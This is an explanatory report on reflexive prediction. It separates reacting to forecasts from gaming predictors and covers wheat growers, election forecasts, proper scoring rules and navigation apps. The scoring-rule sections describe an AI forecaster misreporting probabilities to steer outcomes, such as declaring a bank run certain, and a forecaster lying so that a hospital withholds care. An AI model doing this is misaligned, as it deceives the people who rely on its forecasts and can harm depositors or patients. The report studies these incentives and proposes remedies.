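# Reacting to a Prediction and Gaming the Predictor: First-Order and Second-Order Reflexivity

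## What separates reacting to a prediction from gaming the predictor

A reflexive prediction is one that affects what it predicts. An economist's forecast of a recession, for example, may change what firms and households do next, and so change the recession, whereas an astronomer's forecast of an eclipse has no effect on the eclipse. Economists, sociologists and philosophers have written about reflexive predictions since the 1920s, and computer scientists began studying them in 2020 under the name "performative prediction".

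First-order and second-order reflexivity differ in why people respond to a prediction. In first-order reflexivity, people use the prediction as information and act on it for their own ends, without trying to change the prediction or defeat the predictor. In second-order reflexivity, they choose their conduct for its effect on the predictor, because they want it to give a different answer, learn a different rule, or be wrong.

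The classic example of first-order reflexivity comes from the philosopher Roger Buck in 1963, and Harel (2026) builds on it in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*. An agricultural economist predicts an oversupply of wheat and a sharp fall in its price. Growers hear the forecast, believe it and switch land to other uses. So many do this that the glut never arrives, and the price may even rise a little. The forecast fails because the growers wanted to avoid selling wheat at a low price, not because they wanted to prove it wrong.

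Harel then supposes that the chief economist of a ministry of agriculture controls the wheat price, using a theory that has so far predicted supply and demand well. The growers think the price is too low, but the economist's good record makes their complaint hard to believe. So they produce less wheat than he predicted, even though this costs them profit that season. The resulting shortage makes the price look too low, and the minister may raise it.

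In both stories, growers hear a forecast and produce less wheat, so the harvest figures alone can't distinguish them. The difference is what the growers would do if nobody ever revised a forecast or a price in response to the harvest. Buck's growers would still plant less, because a glut hurts them whatever the economist says next. Harel's growers would have no reason to produce less, because they would lose a season's profit and gain nothing in return.

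Harel suspects that firms in price-controlled markets really do this, and points to the shortages that often follow price caps, in Hungary and elsewhere. This is weak evidence, because economists have other explanations for those shortages and, as Harel admits, a firm that held back goods on purpose would hide it. The ministry story clearly shows why a firm might hold back goods, but it isn't a documented case.

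### Three questions that sort a case

A prediction is a single output about an event or a person, such as a price forecast, a credit score or the label "spam". A predictor, such as an economist, a points formula or a trained model, turns inputs into predictions. In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani distinguished private predictions from public ones and held that only public predictions can alter the course of events, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) summarise in *Performative Prediction*.

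That is true of a forecast that is kept private and never used, but not of a bank's secret credit score, because the bank uses it to refuse loans and the applicants notice. Grunberg's later paper, *Predictability and Reflexivity* (1986), distinguishes reacting to an announced prediction from reacting to discriminatory treatment based on a private one.

The first step in sorting a case is to identify what the agent responds to. She may respond to the predictor's output, as growers do when they read a forecast. She may respond to the rule that produces the output, as when a borrower learns that nearing her credit card limit lowers her score. Or she may respond to how the predictor learns that rule. For example, a sender of junk mail who knows that a filter retrains on users' reports can file false ones. An agent who responds to the rule, or to how it is learned, can act before any prediction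 about her exists.

Conduct is first-order if the agent only uses the predictor's information, and second-order if the agent wants something from the predictor. Buck's growers want to know what the economist knows. The borrower wants a higher score, and she would want it even if the score were worthless as a guide to repayment, so long as the bank relied on it. Second-order conduct need not involve cheating. A borrower who pays off her debts to raise her score is acting on the predictor, but this is improvement, because she also becomes a safer customer and deserves the better score. Gaming, strictly speaking, means changing what the predictor observes without changing the underlying quality.

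The last question is whether the agent's best move depends on how the predictor will respond. It may not, even when the agent wants something from the predictor. A second-order agent's own problem calls for game theory only when the predictor can respond to what the agent does. If a bank publishes a scoring formula and never changes it, a borrower can work out the easiest way to reach the cut-off without guessing what the bank will do next. But if the bank watches what borrowers do and rewrites the formula, she and the bank each have to anticipate what the other will do.

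### Moving the outcome and moving the data

An agent can act on a predictor in two ways. It can wait until a prediction is issued and then make the outcome differ from it, as the growers who hold back wheat do. Or it can change the prediction itself by altering the predictor's inputs, either the agent's own record or the data from which the predictor will learn its next rule.

The older economic literature dealt only with a prediction's effects on outcomes. In machine learning, a prediction can also affect the features, which are the recorded facts about a person that a model uses to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner list this among the differences between that literature and machine learning, and it affects what one can prove. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, studies a setting where features stay fixed. For example, a patient has features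 x, such as age and smoking history, and the predictor gives a probability p of heart disease. The outcome y can then depend on x and p in any way. A doctor who sees a high p may start a treatment that changes y, but the treatment doesn't change the recorded smoking history.

In this setting, Perdomo proves that one can always find a predictor that stays calibrated, using a reasonable amount of data and computing. A predictor is calibrated if events it forecasts at probability p happen in a share p of the cases. The result holds even when predictions tend to defeat themselves or responses jump abruptly. But a calibrated predictor may still be useless, and Perdomo constructs one that explains none of the variation in outcomes. The theorem also does not cover the borrower who changes her file, since x is then no longer fixed.

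The general framework that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner survey covers both reacting to a prediction and gaming the predictor. Its central element is the distribution map, a function D that takes the parameters θ of a model in use and gives the data D(θ), both features and outcomes, that people then produce. The map describes how the data change without specifying what causes the change. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), another survey of the field, can therefore count as performative both a route recommendation that goes wrong because too many drivers follow it and an adversarial attack, in which someone alters an input as little as possible to get a different output from a model.

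This breadth is convenient for an engineer who can observe the data a model will be used on and wants the model to work on those data. It helps less in predicting how people will respond to a rule that nobody has tried yet, because that requires knowing what they want, and the drivers and the attackers want different things.

### What the philosophers were defining

Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory, argued in his 1928 thesis that any economic forecast published with authority would cause economic activity that altered the outcome, so economic theory and statistics alone could never make forecasting possible. Twenty years later the sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy". Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, quotes a definition of the term as a false view of a situation that evokes new behaviour, which makes the view come true. In 1954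 Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, answered Morgenstern by proving that if the outcome varies continuously with the published figure, at least one figure will come true after publication.

In a 1963 paper, Buck tried to define exactly which predictions are reflexive, using four conditions that Harel reproduces. The prediction's truth must depend on whether people hear of it. Hearing of it must be causally necessary for the relevant beliefs. People must believe the prediction and act on it, or be disposed to do so if they heard it. Something about the prediction's publication or the effects of publishing it must be abnormal, or at least unexpected.

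Romanos (1973) replaced all this with a shorter test: a prediction is reflexive if the style in which someone formulates and disseminates it helps make it true or false. Harel objects that this test is too broad. Suppose a scholar predicts how many papers will appear in a certain group of open journals. The number would have been one too high, but the scholar publishes the prediction in one of those journals, and the extra paper makes it true even though nobody has reacted to it.

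Kopec (2011) argues in *A More Fulfilling (and Frustrating) Take on Reflexive Predictions* that the same test is too narrow in another way, because Romanos required publication to be sufficient for the result. Kopec imagines an election in which Smith leads Jones by nine votes among people who have decided, while ten undecided voters will each flip a coin. Smith's chance of winning is above 99.9%, since he loses only if all ten coins go to Jones. A respected analyst then predicts on television that Jones will win, and 18 people who had not meant to vote turn out for Jones. Jones's chance of winning is now above 99.9%. But the broadcast was not sufficient to change the result, because all ten coins could still have gone to Smith. Kopec therefore calls a prediction weakly reflexive if publication changes the probability of the event, and strongly reflexive if publication is sufficient to switch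 the prediction's truth value.

He is mainly concerned with testing theories. Suppose three voters each flip a coin to choose between candidates X and Y, and an analyst hypothesises that voter A will choose X. If the analyst says nothing, X wins with probability 3/4 if the hypothesis is true and 1/4 if it is false, so a win for X favours the hypothesis three to one. If the analyst announces that X will win, and this alone makes voter B choose X, the probabilities become 1 and 1/2. The same win now favours the hypothesis only two to one, although nothing about A has changed. Someone who ignores the effect of the announcement will overrate the evidence.

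None of these definitions mentions the motives of the people who react, so it makes no difference here why B changed sides. Goodhart's law comes closer to including a motive, because a target is something people try to hit. Michelson (2023), in *Reflexive Measurement*, credits the law to the economist Charles Goodhart in the form "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Michelson also distinguishes measurements that change the phenomenon from measurements that change only the data. People who lie in a survey change the data but not their opinions, which is gaming in the strict sense.

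Goodhart's law covers only part of the subject. A driver who avoids a road because of a traffic forecast, for example, is not aiming at any measure. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* explicitly rejects the idea that performative prediction is just a repackaging of Goodhart's law.

These accounts all concern people, but there is an old dispute over whether a machine could react to a prediction as they do. In 1956 Adolf Grünbaum described a missile that is about to miss its target. A computer predicts the miss and sends new instructions, the missile turns and hits, and so the prediction fails. Grünbaum saw no difference in principle between this case and that of the wheat growers. Buck replied that the missile obeys orders, whereas growers act on beliefs. Harel holds that only agents can react in the relevant sense, and he defines an agent as anything that acts on beliefs to reach its goals.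 He thinks humans are the only agents known so far but sees no reason why advanced AI systems could not be agents too.

### Similar names for different things

"First-order" and "second-order" are not settled labels. In *Reflexivity and fragility*, Northcott (2022) notes that writers have defined reflexivity in several ways and sometimes treat "reactivity" and "performativity" as synonyms for it. Two related classifications are easy to confuse with the two orders.

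According to BusinessLive's *Rand's role as a risk barometer*, Yuval Noah Harari's book *Sapiens* distinguishes two levels of chaos. Level-one chaotic systems, such as the weather, do not react to predictions about them, while level-two systems, such as markets, do. If a program could forecast tomorrow's oil price perfectly, the price would move to that level today and the forecast would fail. Traders who buy on that forecast are using information, whereas a trader who places sham orders to mislead the program is gaming it. Both behaviors belong to level two, so Harari's distinction separates reflexive systems from non-reflexive ones but does not separate first-order from second-order reflexivity.

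Game theorists also use ranks of reflexion to measure how deeply a player reasons about other players. *Reflexion in mathematical models of decision-making* (Novikov, Korepanov and Chkhartishvili, 2018) reviews models in which a player of rank 0 acts at random, a player of rank 1 chooses the best response to rank-0 players, a player of rank 2 chooses the best response to rank-1 players, and so on. (The paper also uses "reflexion of the first kind" for thinking about one's own beliefs, and "of the second kind" for thinking about other people's.) Whether someone is first-order or second-order in this report's sense depends on what they reason about, not how deeply. A driver who thinks three steps ahead about other drivers is still first-order, and a borrower who polishes her file is second-order even if she never imagines that the bank might change its formula.

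### Harel's weak, strong and vicious reactions

Harel's scheme is the closest published one to the distinction between first-order and second-order reflexivity. It sorts reactions that defeat a prediction by whether anyone could have predicted the reaction and whether the agents aim to falsify the prediction. Harel's terms "weak" and "strong" are unrelated to Kopec's use of the same words.

| Reaction | Predictable? | Aims to falsify? | Can a public prediction still come true? | Order |
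| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weak | Yes | No | Often, but not always | First |
| Strong | No | No | Never | First |
| Vicious | Either | Yes | Never | Second, by moving the outcome |

Buck's growers react weakly. For a strong reaction, Harel imagines a physicist who correctly works out that an asteroid will hit the Earth in 100 days and that no existing technology can stop it. An engineer reads this and invents a technology that can. His aim is to prevent the impact, and the physicist's error is a by-product, though it may seem odd to deny that the engineer wants the prediction to be false. Harel also cites the real case of the snow leopard. Some decades ago, scientists expected the species to die out soon. Governments and conservation bodies acted, and in 2017 the International Union for Conservation of Nature took it off the endangered list. The conservationists' conduct is first-order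 because they were trying to save the leopards, not to prove the scientists wrong.

The "never" for strong reactions looks overstated. If nobody can foresee how people will respond, nobody can work out which forecast would come true, but a forecast might still come true by luck. Harel grants that inventiveness is a problem for private predictions too, since people can be creative without hearing a forecast.

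A second difficulty with the vicious kind is that Harel's general definition requires the reacting agents to believe the prediction is true. Growers who plan to falsify a forecast can hardly believe it will come true. They fit the definition only if believing a forecast means believing it would have come true had they behaved as usual.

Harel's scheme fits the two orders worst when second-order conduct works through the data. A borrower who games her score acts before the bank has scored her, so there is no published prediction for her to falsify. She wants a favourable prediction, not a wrong one, and if she then repays the loan in full, the prediction comes true. Her conduct is therefore not weak, strong or vicious in Harel's sense. This is not a fault for Harel's purpose, which was to explain how theories lose their predictive success, but the scheme leaves out much of what people do to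 scoring systems and filters.

Northcott raises a more general doubt about whether reflexivity deserves so much attention. He argues that what matters for scientific method is fragility, meaning that one cannot predict when a relation will hold. His example of reflexivity without fragility is dog breeding. People's ideas of what a dog should be have changed dogs enormously, yet breeders can reliably predict the rough results of their interventions. If he is right, the two orders are worth separating only if they differ in how predictable people's reactions are. There is some reason to think they do, since Buck's growers gain nothing by surprising the economist, whereas someone who wants a forecaster to fail gains a good deal by surprising the forecaster.

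### The vocabulary of games

Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what several parties, called players, do. A player can be a person or an institution such as a bank. A player's best response is the strategy that serves it best, given the other players' strategies. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which each is a best response to the others, so no player gains by changing strategy alone.

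Buck's growers are already in a game of this kind with one another. A grower who keeps planting wheat sells into a shortage if all the others give it up, and into a glut if none of them do. So analyzing first-order reflexivity can also require game theory. But the economist is not a player in the growers' game, because no grower's profit depends on what the economist does after publishing.

Matching coins is the simplest game in which it helps to be unpredictable. Two players each lay down a coin. One wins a pound from the other if the faces match and loses a pound if they differ. This is a zero-sum game, since one player's gain is the other's loss. A player who always shows heads will lose to anyone who notices, and the only equilibrium is for both to choose heads or tails at random with equal chances. Choosing at random among actions with chosen probabilities is called a mixed strategy.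 Few dealings with a predictor are as hostile as this game. A bank and a reliable borrower, for example, both gain when the loan goes through.

The order of moves also matters. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player commits to a strategy first, anticipating the other's best response. A bank that announces a lending rule and sticks to it is the leader, and its borrowers are followers. Each borrower only has to calculate a best response to the rule, but the bank has to anticipate those responses when it chooses the rule. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner apply the same idea to any model whose designer wants the lowest error after the population has responded, whatever its reasons for responding. Drivers on their way home can therefore be followers just as fraudsters can, even though the drivers' payoffs depend on the traffic and the fraudsters' depend on the model's predictions about them.

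## Election forecasts that voters read

An election forecast is close to a pure case of first-order reflexivity. Some voters who read that a candidate is ahead will change their vote or not vote at all, because they want to back a winner, help a loser or avoid wasting a vote. Few of them care whether the forecaster is right, unlike people who want a forecast to fail or traders who place bets to move the published odds. But if the forecaster doesn't allow for these voters' reactions, publishing an otherwise accurate forecast may make it wrong.

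Even if voters react to a published forecast, at least one forecast would come true if published, under conditions that Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) set out for market prices in *The Predictability of Social Events* and Simon set out for elections. Let the response function R(p) be the share of the vote that a candidate receives after the forecaster publishes the share p. A forecast comes true if R(p) = p, and such a p is called a fixed point. At least one fixed point exists if the outcome lies between finite limits and R is continuous, meaning that a very small change in the forecast never makes the result jump.

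For a single candidate, the proof is short. A vote share lies between 0 and 1. Let h(p) = R(p) − p, the amount by which the result exceeds the forecast. If the forecaster publishes 0, the result can't be lower, so h(0) is zero or positive. If she publishes 1, the result can't be higher, so h(1) is zero or negative. Since R is continuous, h is too, and a continuous function can't go from positive to negative without passing through zero (the intermediate value theorem). So h equals zero for some forecast from 0 to 1, and that forecast matches the result. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner present Simon's version as a drawing exercise in which nobody can draw a line from the left edge of a square to the right edge without touching the diagonal or lifting the pencil. With several parties, the forecast is a list of shares, and the proof needs Brouwer's fixed point theorem, which extends the same idea to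 more dimensions.

### Finding the forecast that comes true

Suppose a candidate would get 52% of the vote if forecasters called the race a tie, and each extra point in the forecast brings her another 0.4 points through a bandwagon effect, because some voters like to side with the leader. If p is the published forecast, her vote share is R(p) = 0.52 + 0.4(p − 0.5). If the forecaster publishes 52%, she gets 52.8%. If the forecaster corrects the figure to 52.8%, she gets 53.12%, and the next correction produces 53.25%. Each correction leaves 40% of the previous error, so the figures settle at about 53.3%. The forecaster could also find this figure in one step by solving p = R(p), which gives p ≈ 0.5333.

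Repeated correction doesn't always reach a fixed point, even where one exists. Suppose voters favour the underdog so strongly that each extra point in the forecast lowers the candidate's result by 1.5 points, and the fixed point is 50.8%. A forecaster who starts at 52% sees a result of 49%, corrects to 49% and sees 53.5%, then corrects to 53.5% and sees 46.75%. The error grows each time. With a straight-line response, correction settles only if a one-point change in the forecast moves the result by less than a point in either direction.

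Solving the equation avoids this problem but requires the forecaster to know R. In *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, Palacio-Vera (2023) points out that this is demanding because R depends on how far people believe the forecast. In the bandwagon example, if only half the responsive voters believe it, the effect falls from 0.4 to 0.2 and the fixed point moves from 53.3% to 52.5%. A forecaster who expected everyone to believe her and published 53.3% would see a result of about 52.7%. So forecasters may never find a correct public forecast even when one exists.

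Palacio-Vera's model relaxes this requirement for some groups. In the model, "hermits" do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding a busy road, and "trackers" do what they expect others to do, like depositors in a bank run. Both revise their expectations after each error. If a significant share of the group are hermits, a forecaster who can make a correct private prediction can also make a correct public one, even without knowing how many people believe her. If all are trackers and all believe her, her credibility matters more than her knowledge of the group, because her public prediction can come true even though her private one would have been wrong.

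### When no forecast comes true

A forecast can be impossible to get right even if no voter cares whether the forecaster is right. Suppose a party needs 5% of the vote to enter parliament. If the forecast puts it below 5%, worried supporters rally and the party gets 6%. If the forecast puts it at 5% or more, some supporters feel safe voting for another party they also like, and the party gets 4%. A forecast of 4% therefore leads to a result of 6%, and a forecast of 6% leads to 4%. Every other forecast is wrong too, because the result is always 4% or 6%. The theorem doesn't apply because R jumps at the threshold.

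Harel collects several objections to the assumption of continuity. Aubert (1982) pointed out that electorates are finite. In a town with ten voters, a candidate's share can be 40% or 50% but never 42%, so it can't vary continuously. Øfsti and Østerberg (1982) observed that people read forecasts as round numbers. A voter who sees 42.8752% thinks of 43%, so small changes in the published figure have no effect until the rounded figure changes. Henshel (1995) used the example of shop prices, where retailers charge $39.99 because many customers who would pay that refuse to pay $40. He suggested that the theorem might be logically valid but apply to no cases.

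If they are right, the theorem no longer guarantees a fixed point, but one may still exist, and Harel accepts that each case must then be examined separately. Henshel's example also needs a further step, because it shows a jump in how much people buy as a price changes, while the theorem concerns how a published forecast changes the price.

It matters a good deal whether a candidate's result jumps up or down as the forecast rises. Suppose a higher forecast never lowers the result, as in a pure bandwagon. In the ten-voter town, a forecaster could start at zero votes and repeatedly replace the forecast with the result it produces. The forecasts can only rise or stay the same, and there are only eleven possible values, so they must stop at one that comes true, even if the result doesn't change continuously with the forecast. The party at the 5% threshold may have no such forecast because its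 result jumps down as its forecast rises.

Approximate fixed points answer most of the remaining objections about finite electorates and rounding. Suppose a continuous curve describes how voters respond to a forecast, and the actual result is the curve's value rounded to the nearest whole vote. A forecast at a fixed point of the curve then misses the actual result by at most half a vote, which is 5 percentage points in a town of ten voters but only 0.00005 points in an electorate of a million. Rounding by readers also causes little error in the bandwagon example. If the forecaster publishes 53.2%, voters round it to 53%, and the candidate gets exactly 53.2%.

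But an approximate fixed point doesn't solve the forecaster's problem at the 5% threshold. Her best option is to publish exactly 5%, which is still wrong by a full percentage point, and the party's place in parliament depends on that point. Unlike in the ten-voter town, many voters change their minds at the same figure, because they all face the same legal threshold.

Real voters might not all switch at exactly 5%. Suppose instead that the party's result falls steadily from 6% to 4% as the forecast rises from 4.9% to 5.1%. R is now continuous, and a forecast of 5% comes true. But a forecast of 4.95% leads to a result of 5.5%, and a forecast of 5.05% leads to 4.5%. An error of 0.05 points in the forecast moves the result by half a point. The sampling error of an ordinary poll is much larger than 0.05 points, so the theorem holds here but is of little use to the forecaster.

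Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, extended Grunberg and Modigliani's work to a model of a whole exchange economy under uncertainty. He found that even in an otherwise well-behaved economy with no odd thresholds, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it draws on a very narrow class of data.

### How strongly voters respond

This matters in practice only if forecasts move votes by more than a trivial amount, and researchers disagree about how much they do. In *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*, Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues note that published studies differ on how strong the bandwagon and underdog effects are. They attribute the bandwagon effect to heuristic processing (quick judgement by rule of thumb) and the underdog effect to concerns about fairness.

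If bandwagon and underdog effects occur in the same electorate, they partly cancel, so a small overall effect doesn't show that voters ignore forecasts. Suppose each forecast point above 50% wins a candidate 0.4 points from voters who like to back the leader and loses her 0.3 points among voters who feel sorry for her opponent. The net effect is only 0.1 points per forecast point, and a forecaster who ignored the forecast's influence and published 52% would be wrong by 0.2 points.

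Besco (2016) found a bandwagon effect among partisans in a survey experiment on a national sample of American citizens. Partisans were less likely to support a candidate who was substantially behind in the polls, especially if they often discussed their vote with other people. This suggests that people respond to polls partly for social reasons. The experiment is weaker evidence about turnout, because stating a preference in a survey takes almost no effort, while voters have to decide whether voting is worth the trip.

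A forecaster's past record isn't much help in measuring a forecast's effect on the vote. In the bandwagon example, a forecaster who publishes 53.3% sees the candidate get 53.3%, and she can't tell from that result that her forecast supplied part of the vote. In *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction*, King and Mertens (2023) point out that self-fulfilling predictions in general produce no error signal, so mistakes in making them are easy to overlook.

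One way around this is to assign forecasts at random, as Rosenthal and Jacobson did in a 1968 school experiment that King and Mertens describe. The researchers gave all the children in a school an intelligence test, chose about 20% of them at random, and told the teachers that these children's scores predicted remarkable intellectual gains over the next eight months. When the researchers retested everyone, the chosen children had gained significantly more IQ points than the others across the school as a whole. Since the forecasts contained no information about the children, the difference must have come from the teachers' response to them or from chance. King and Mertens also cite a later review that warns against overstating the size of such effects. The effect is harder to measure in elections than in schools because nobody can randomly assign a national forecast to some voters and keep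 it from the rest for long.

### A forecaster who wants a good score

So far the forecaster has only tried to find a figure that comes true. Suppose instead that she knows how voters will respond and wants the best possible accuracy score. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves that these two aims generally lead to different forecasts.

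A scoring rule gives a forecaster points according to the probabilities she reported and what then happened. It is strictly proper if she gets the highest expected score only by reporting what she believes, assuming that her report can't affect the outcome. A common example is the quadratic rule. The forecaster receives twice the probability she gave to the actual outcome, minus the sum of the squares of all the probabilities she reported. If she says a candidate will win with probability p and the true chance is q, her expected score is

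S(p, q) = 1 − 2q + 4pq − 2p².

If q is fixed, the slope of this expression in p is 4(q − p), so the best report is p = q. Now let the chance of winning depend on the report, so that q = R(p). (R here gives a chance of winning rather than a vote share.) The slope becomes

4(R(p) − p) + R′(p)(4p − 2),

where R′(p) is the rate at which the chance of winning rises with the report. The first term still pulls the report towards the truth. The second comes from the forecaster's influence. For a candidate already above 50% who gains from a good forecast, it pushes the report upwards, because an outcome closer to certainty is easier to score well on.

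In this example, a candidate has a 60% chance of winning if the published forecast is 60%, and each additional percentage point in the forecast raises her chance by 0.4 percentage points. The expected scores are as follows.

| Published chance | Actual chance after publication | Expected score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 60% | 0.520 |
| 70% | 64% | 0.532 |
| 80% | 68% | 0.536 |
| 100% | 76% | 0.520 |

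The forecaster's best report is 80%, which is 12 points above the actual chance of 68%. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways of predicting well, learning and steering. Learning means fitting the world as it is, and steering means moving the world to a state that is easier to predict. Here the forecaster loses on learning but gains more on steering. If the chance of winning stayed at 60%, reporting 80% would score 0.440, which is 0.080 less than reporting 60%. But raising the actual chance to 68% adds 0.096 to her score. She is acting as a Stackelberg leader, though the voters still use the forecast only as information.

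Oesterheld and colleagues show that this problem affects every strictly proper scoring rule, not just the quadratic one. For any such rule and any forecast p\* that gives every outcome some chance, there is a response function for which p\* is the only fixed point, yet another report scores higher. Their proof starts with a world in which every forecast comes true. There, any strictly proper rule gives higher scores to more extreme forecasts in at least one direction, so some other forecast p′ scores higher than p\*. The proof then bends the response very slightly towards p\*, so that only p\* still comes true. This barely changes the score for p′, so it still beats p\*. They also prove that, under fairly mild conditions, the best report for a randomly drawn smooth response function is almost never a fixed point, unless it rules out some outcome.

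The best report can stray further from the actual chance when the forecaster has more influence. Under the quadratic rule with two outcomes, the gap between them is at most the slope of the response times the report's distance from 50%. In the table, this limit is 0.4 × 30 = 12 points, which equals the gap found. Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated forecasts with five possible outcomes and randomly generated linear responses. Across the 948 runs that finished, the reported and resulting probabilities differed by an average of 0.100, measured as the square root of the summed squared differences. Because the responses were invented, this result shows that large errors are easy to produce in a toy model, but it doesn't measure their size in elections.

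Where several forecasts would come true, the forecaster can also choose among them. Oesterheld and colleagues imagine a newspaper whose AI system predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, while readers use the prediction to decide whether to withdraw their money. After a forecast of p, the chance of a run is

R(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

Announcing a forecast of 10%, 60% or 90% makes the chance of a run equal to the forecast. Under the quadratic rule, the honest forecasts of 10% and 90% each have an expected score of 0.82, against 0.52 for 60%. A forecaster who must be honest therefore cannot improve her expected score by choosing 10%, which probably saves the bank, over 90%, which probably ruins it. If she is free to misreport, she does best by announcing that a run is certain, even though she has no wish to harm the bank. The chance of a run is then 94.6% and her expected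 score is 0.892, compared with 0.844 for the best reassuring forecast, about 3%.

### Changing how forecasters earn their scores

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, for questions with two outcomes, some scoring rules can bring the forecaster's best report as close to the truth as one likes, provided there is a known limit on how steeply the outcome responds to the forecast. Rewards under these rules grow exponentially with the reported probability, so accuracy matters far more at some probabilities than at others. They note that one might have to offer a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two-thirds and a few cents near one-half. They also prove that every rule with such a guarantee has this defect. If several forecasts would come true, the forecaster still has a reason to pick the highest or the lowest of them.

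With three or more outcomes, as in an election with three candidates, no proper scoring rule can do the same. Some error remains possible under any rule, and when the forecaster's influence is small, the possible error is at least proportional to that influence.

Another approach is to stop rewarding the forecaster for her influence. She treats the chances that followed her last forecast as fixed and chooses the report that scores best against them. Then she observes the new chances and repeats. If the forecasts settle, they settle at a fixed point that depends on the starting forecast. In the bank example, a newspaper that starts below 60% ends at 10%, and one that starts above 60% ends at 90%. The forecaster no longer selects the outcome to improve her score, but depositors whose newspaper happened to start at 65% are no better off. The method also needs many similar events or a good model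 of the response, because a single bank rarely lasts through enough runs to provide the data.

Another option is to divide the influence among several forecasters. Hudson (2025) shows in *Joint Scoring Rules* that two can be enough when a decision maker uses their forecasts to choose an action. His example is a hospital that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% risk without this care and a 20% risk with it. As with the party at the 5% threshold, no single forecast can come true, because a forecast above 70% leads to a risk of 20% and any other forecast leads to a risk of 90%. The best-scoring forecast is exactly 70%, just low enough to deny these patients the care.

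The hospital could instead ask for two forecasts, one for each action. Honest forecasts would put the risk at 90% without extra care and 20% with it. The hospital would then give the care, and under the quadratic rule the forecaster would expect to score 0.68. But if she claims that the risk with extra care is 95%, the hospital withholds it, and she expects to score 0.82 for her accurate forecast of 90%. Nobody catches the lie, because no patient receives the care. Othman and Sandholm (2010) proved that when a decision maker consults one forecaster and always takes the action that looks best, only a scoring rule that favours some outcomes over others can avoid this problem.

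Hudson solves this by subtracting the average score of the other forecasters from each forecaster's score. Suppose the first forecaster tells the same lie while a second reports 20%. Under one of Hudson's decision rules, the hospital considers only the most favourable forecast for each action, so it gives the extra care. The honest forecaster then scores 0.68 and the liar −0.445, so after the subtraction the honest one has 1.125. If both are honest, both score zero whichever action the hospital takes, so neither gains by steering it towards the more predictable one. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the decision maker takes the action she would most prefer if she knew the truth, and that the forecasts for that action are honest. Forecasts for the other actions may not be.

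The proof assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities, which is a strong assumption for a hospital and even stronger for an election. Hudson also reports experiments in a toy environment, where models trained on the zero-sum objective did not learn to steer outcomes. This training could also remove manipulative behaviour that models had already learned.

Hudson's theorem doesn't directly cover elections, because an electorate is not a decision maker choosing between conditional forecasts. But subtracting the rival's score also works in the example of the candidate with a 60% chance, if voters respond to the average of two published forecasts. When both forecasters say 60%, each nets zero. If one moves to 80%, the average becomes 70% and the candidate's actual chance rises to 64%. Before subtraction, the forecaster who moved now expects a score of 0.488, while her rival, who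 is closer to the truth, expects 0.536. Her move makes the election easier to predict, but this helps her rival more than it helps her. The subtraction removes only the incentive that comes from the score, so a forecaster who wants the candidate to win may still publish 80%.

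## Navigation apps: drivers who reroute and residents who fake traffic

A navigation app predicts how long each route will take, and drivers use these predictions to choose a route. They only want to arrive sooner, so their behavior is first-order. The app's predictions depend on data from drivers' phones and on reports from users. Some people who live beside a recommended shortcut have sent in false reports to get traffic off their street, which is second-order behavior.

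### A thousand drivers and two roads

Suppose 1,000 drivers travel to the same town every morning and can take either of two roads. The highway always takes 30 minutes, however many cars are on it. The back road takes 10 + n/25 minutes, where n is the number of cars on it. At first only 100 drivers know the back road, and it takes them 14 minutes. An app then shows the 14-minute figure to everyone. If all 1,000 take the back road, the trip takes 50 minutes. The 900 who switched expected to save 16 minutes but lost 20. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* describes the same problem for a crowd leaving a concert, when an accident has partly blocked the main road and a small country road looks faster.

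Publishing yesterday's travel time doesn't help. If the app shows 50 minutes for the back road, everyone takes the highway and the back road takes 10. If it then shows 10, everyone returns to the back road, which takes 50 again. Because the result jumps from 50 to 10 as the forecast passes 30, the theorem about election forecasts does not guarantee that an accurate forecast exists here. A forecast of 30 minutes can still come true, but only if drivers who see equal times for both routes happen to split evenly.

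The two roads take equally long when 10 + n/25 = 30, so n = 500. This split is a Nash equilibrium because no driver can save time by switching roads. A driver who left the highway would be the 501st car on the back road and take slightly more than 30 minutes, and a driver who left the back road would still take 30. Game theorists call this a congestion game. Players choose among shared resources, such as roads, and how good each resource is depends on how many players choose it.

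Like Buck's wheat growers, these drivers are first-order agents in a game with one another, since each must guess what the others will do to find the best route. They would behave the same way if someone posted the travel times on a board. The app only reports those times and has no stake in which road anyone takes, so it isn't a player.

Random choice is useful here as well as in hostile games such as matching coins. If the drivers can't coordinate, each might as well toss a coin. This stops them from all choosing the same road; it isn't meant to hide their plans from anyone. On about 19 mornings in 20, the back road will then have between 468 and 532 cars, and its travel time will be within about 1.3 minutes of 30.

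At equilibrium, the drivers' average journey takes 30 minutes, up from 28.4 before the app. The 400 newcomers to the back road save nothing, and the 100 drivers who already used it lose 16 minutes each. The average would be lowest, at 27.5 minutes, if 250 cars used the back road, which would then take 20 minutes. But the other 750 drivers would have to stay on a road that they can see is ten minutes slower.

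This result depends on the assumption that the highway never slows down. On a real highway, every car that leaves makes the journey a little faster for those who stay, so an app may help everyone, though this would need to be measured.

### What routing apps do to traffic

Whether the back road saves time depends on how many drivers follow the app. If only 200 of the 900 highway drivers switch, the back road has 300 cars and takes 22 minutes, so the drivers who switched still save eight minutes each. Once more than 400 switch, the back road is slower than the highway.

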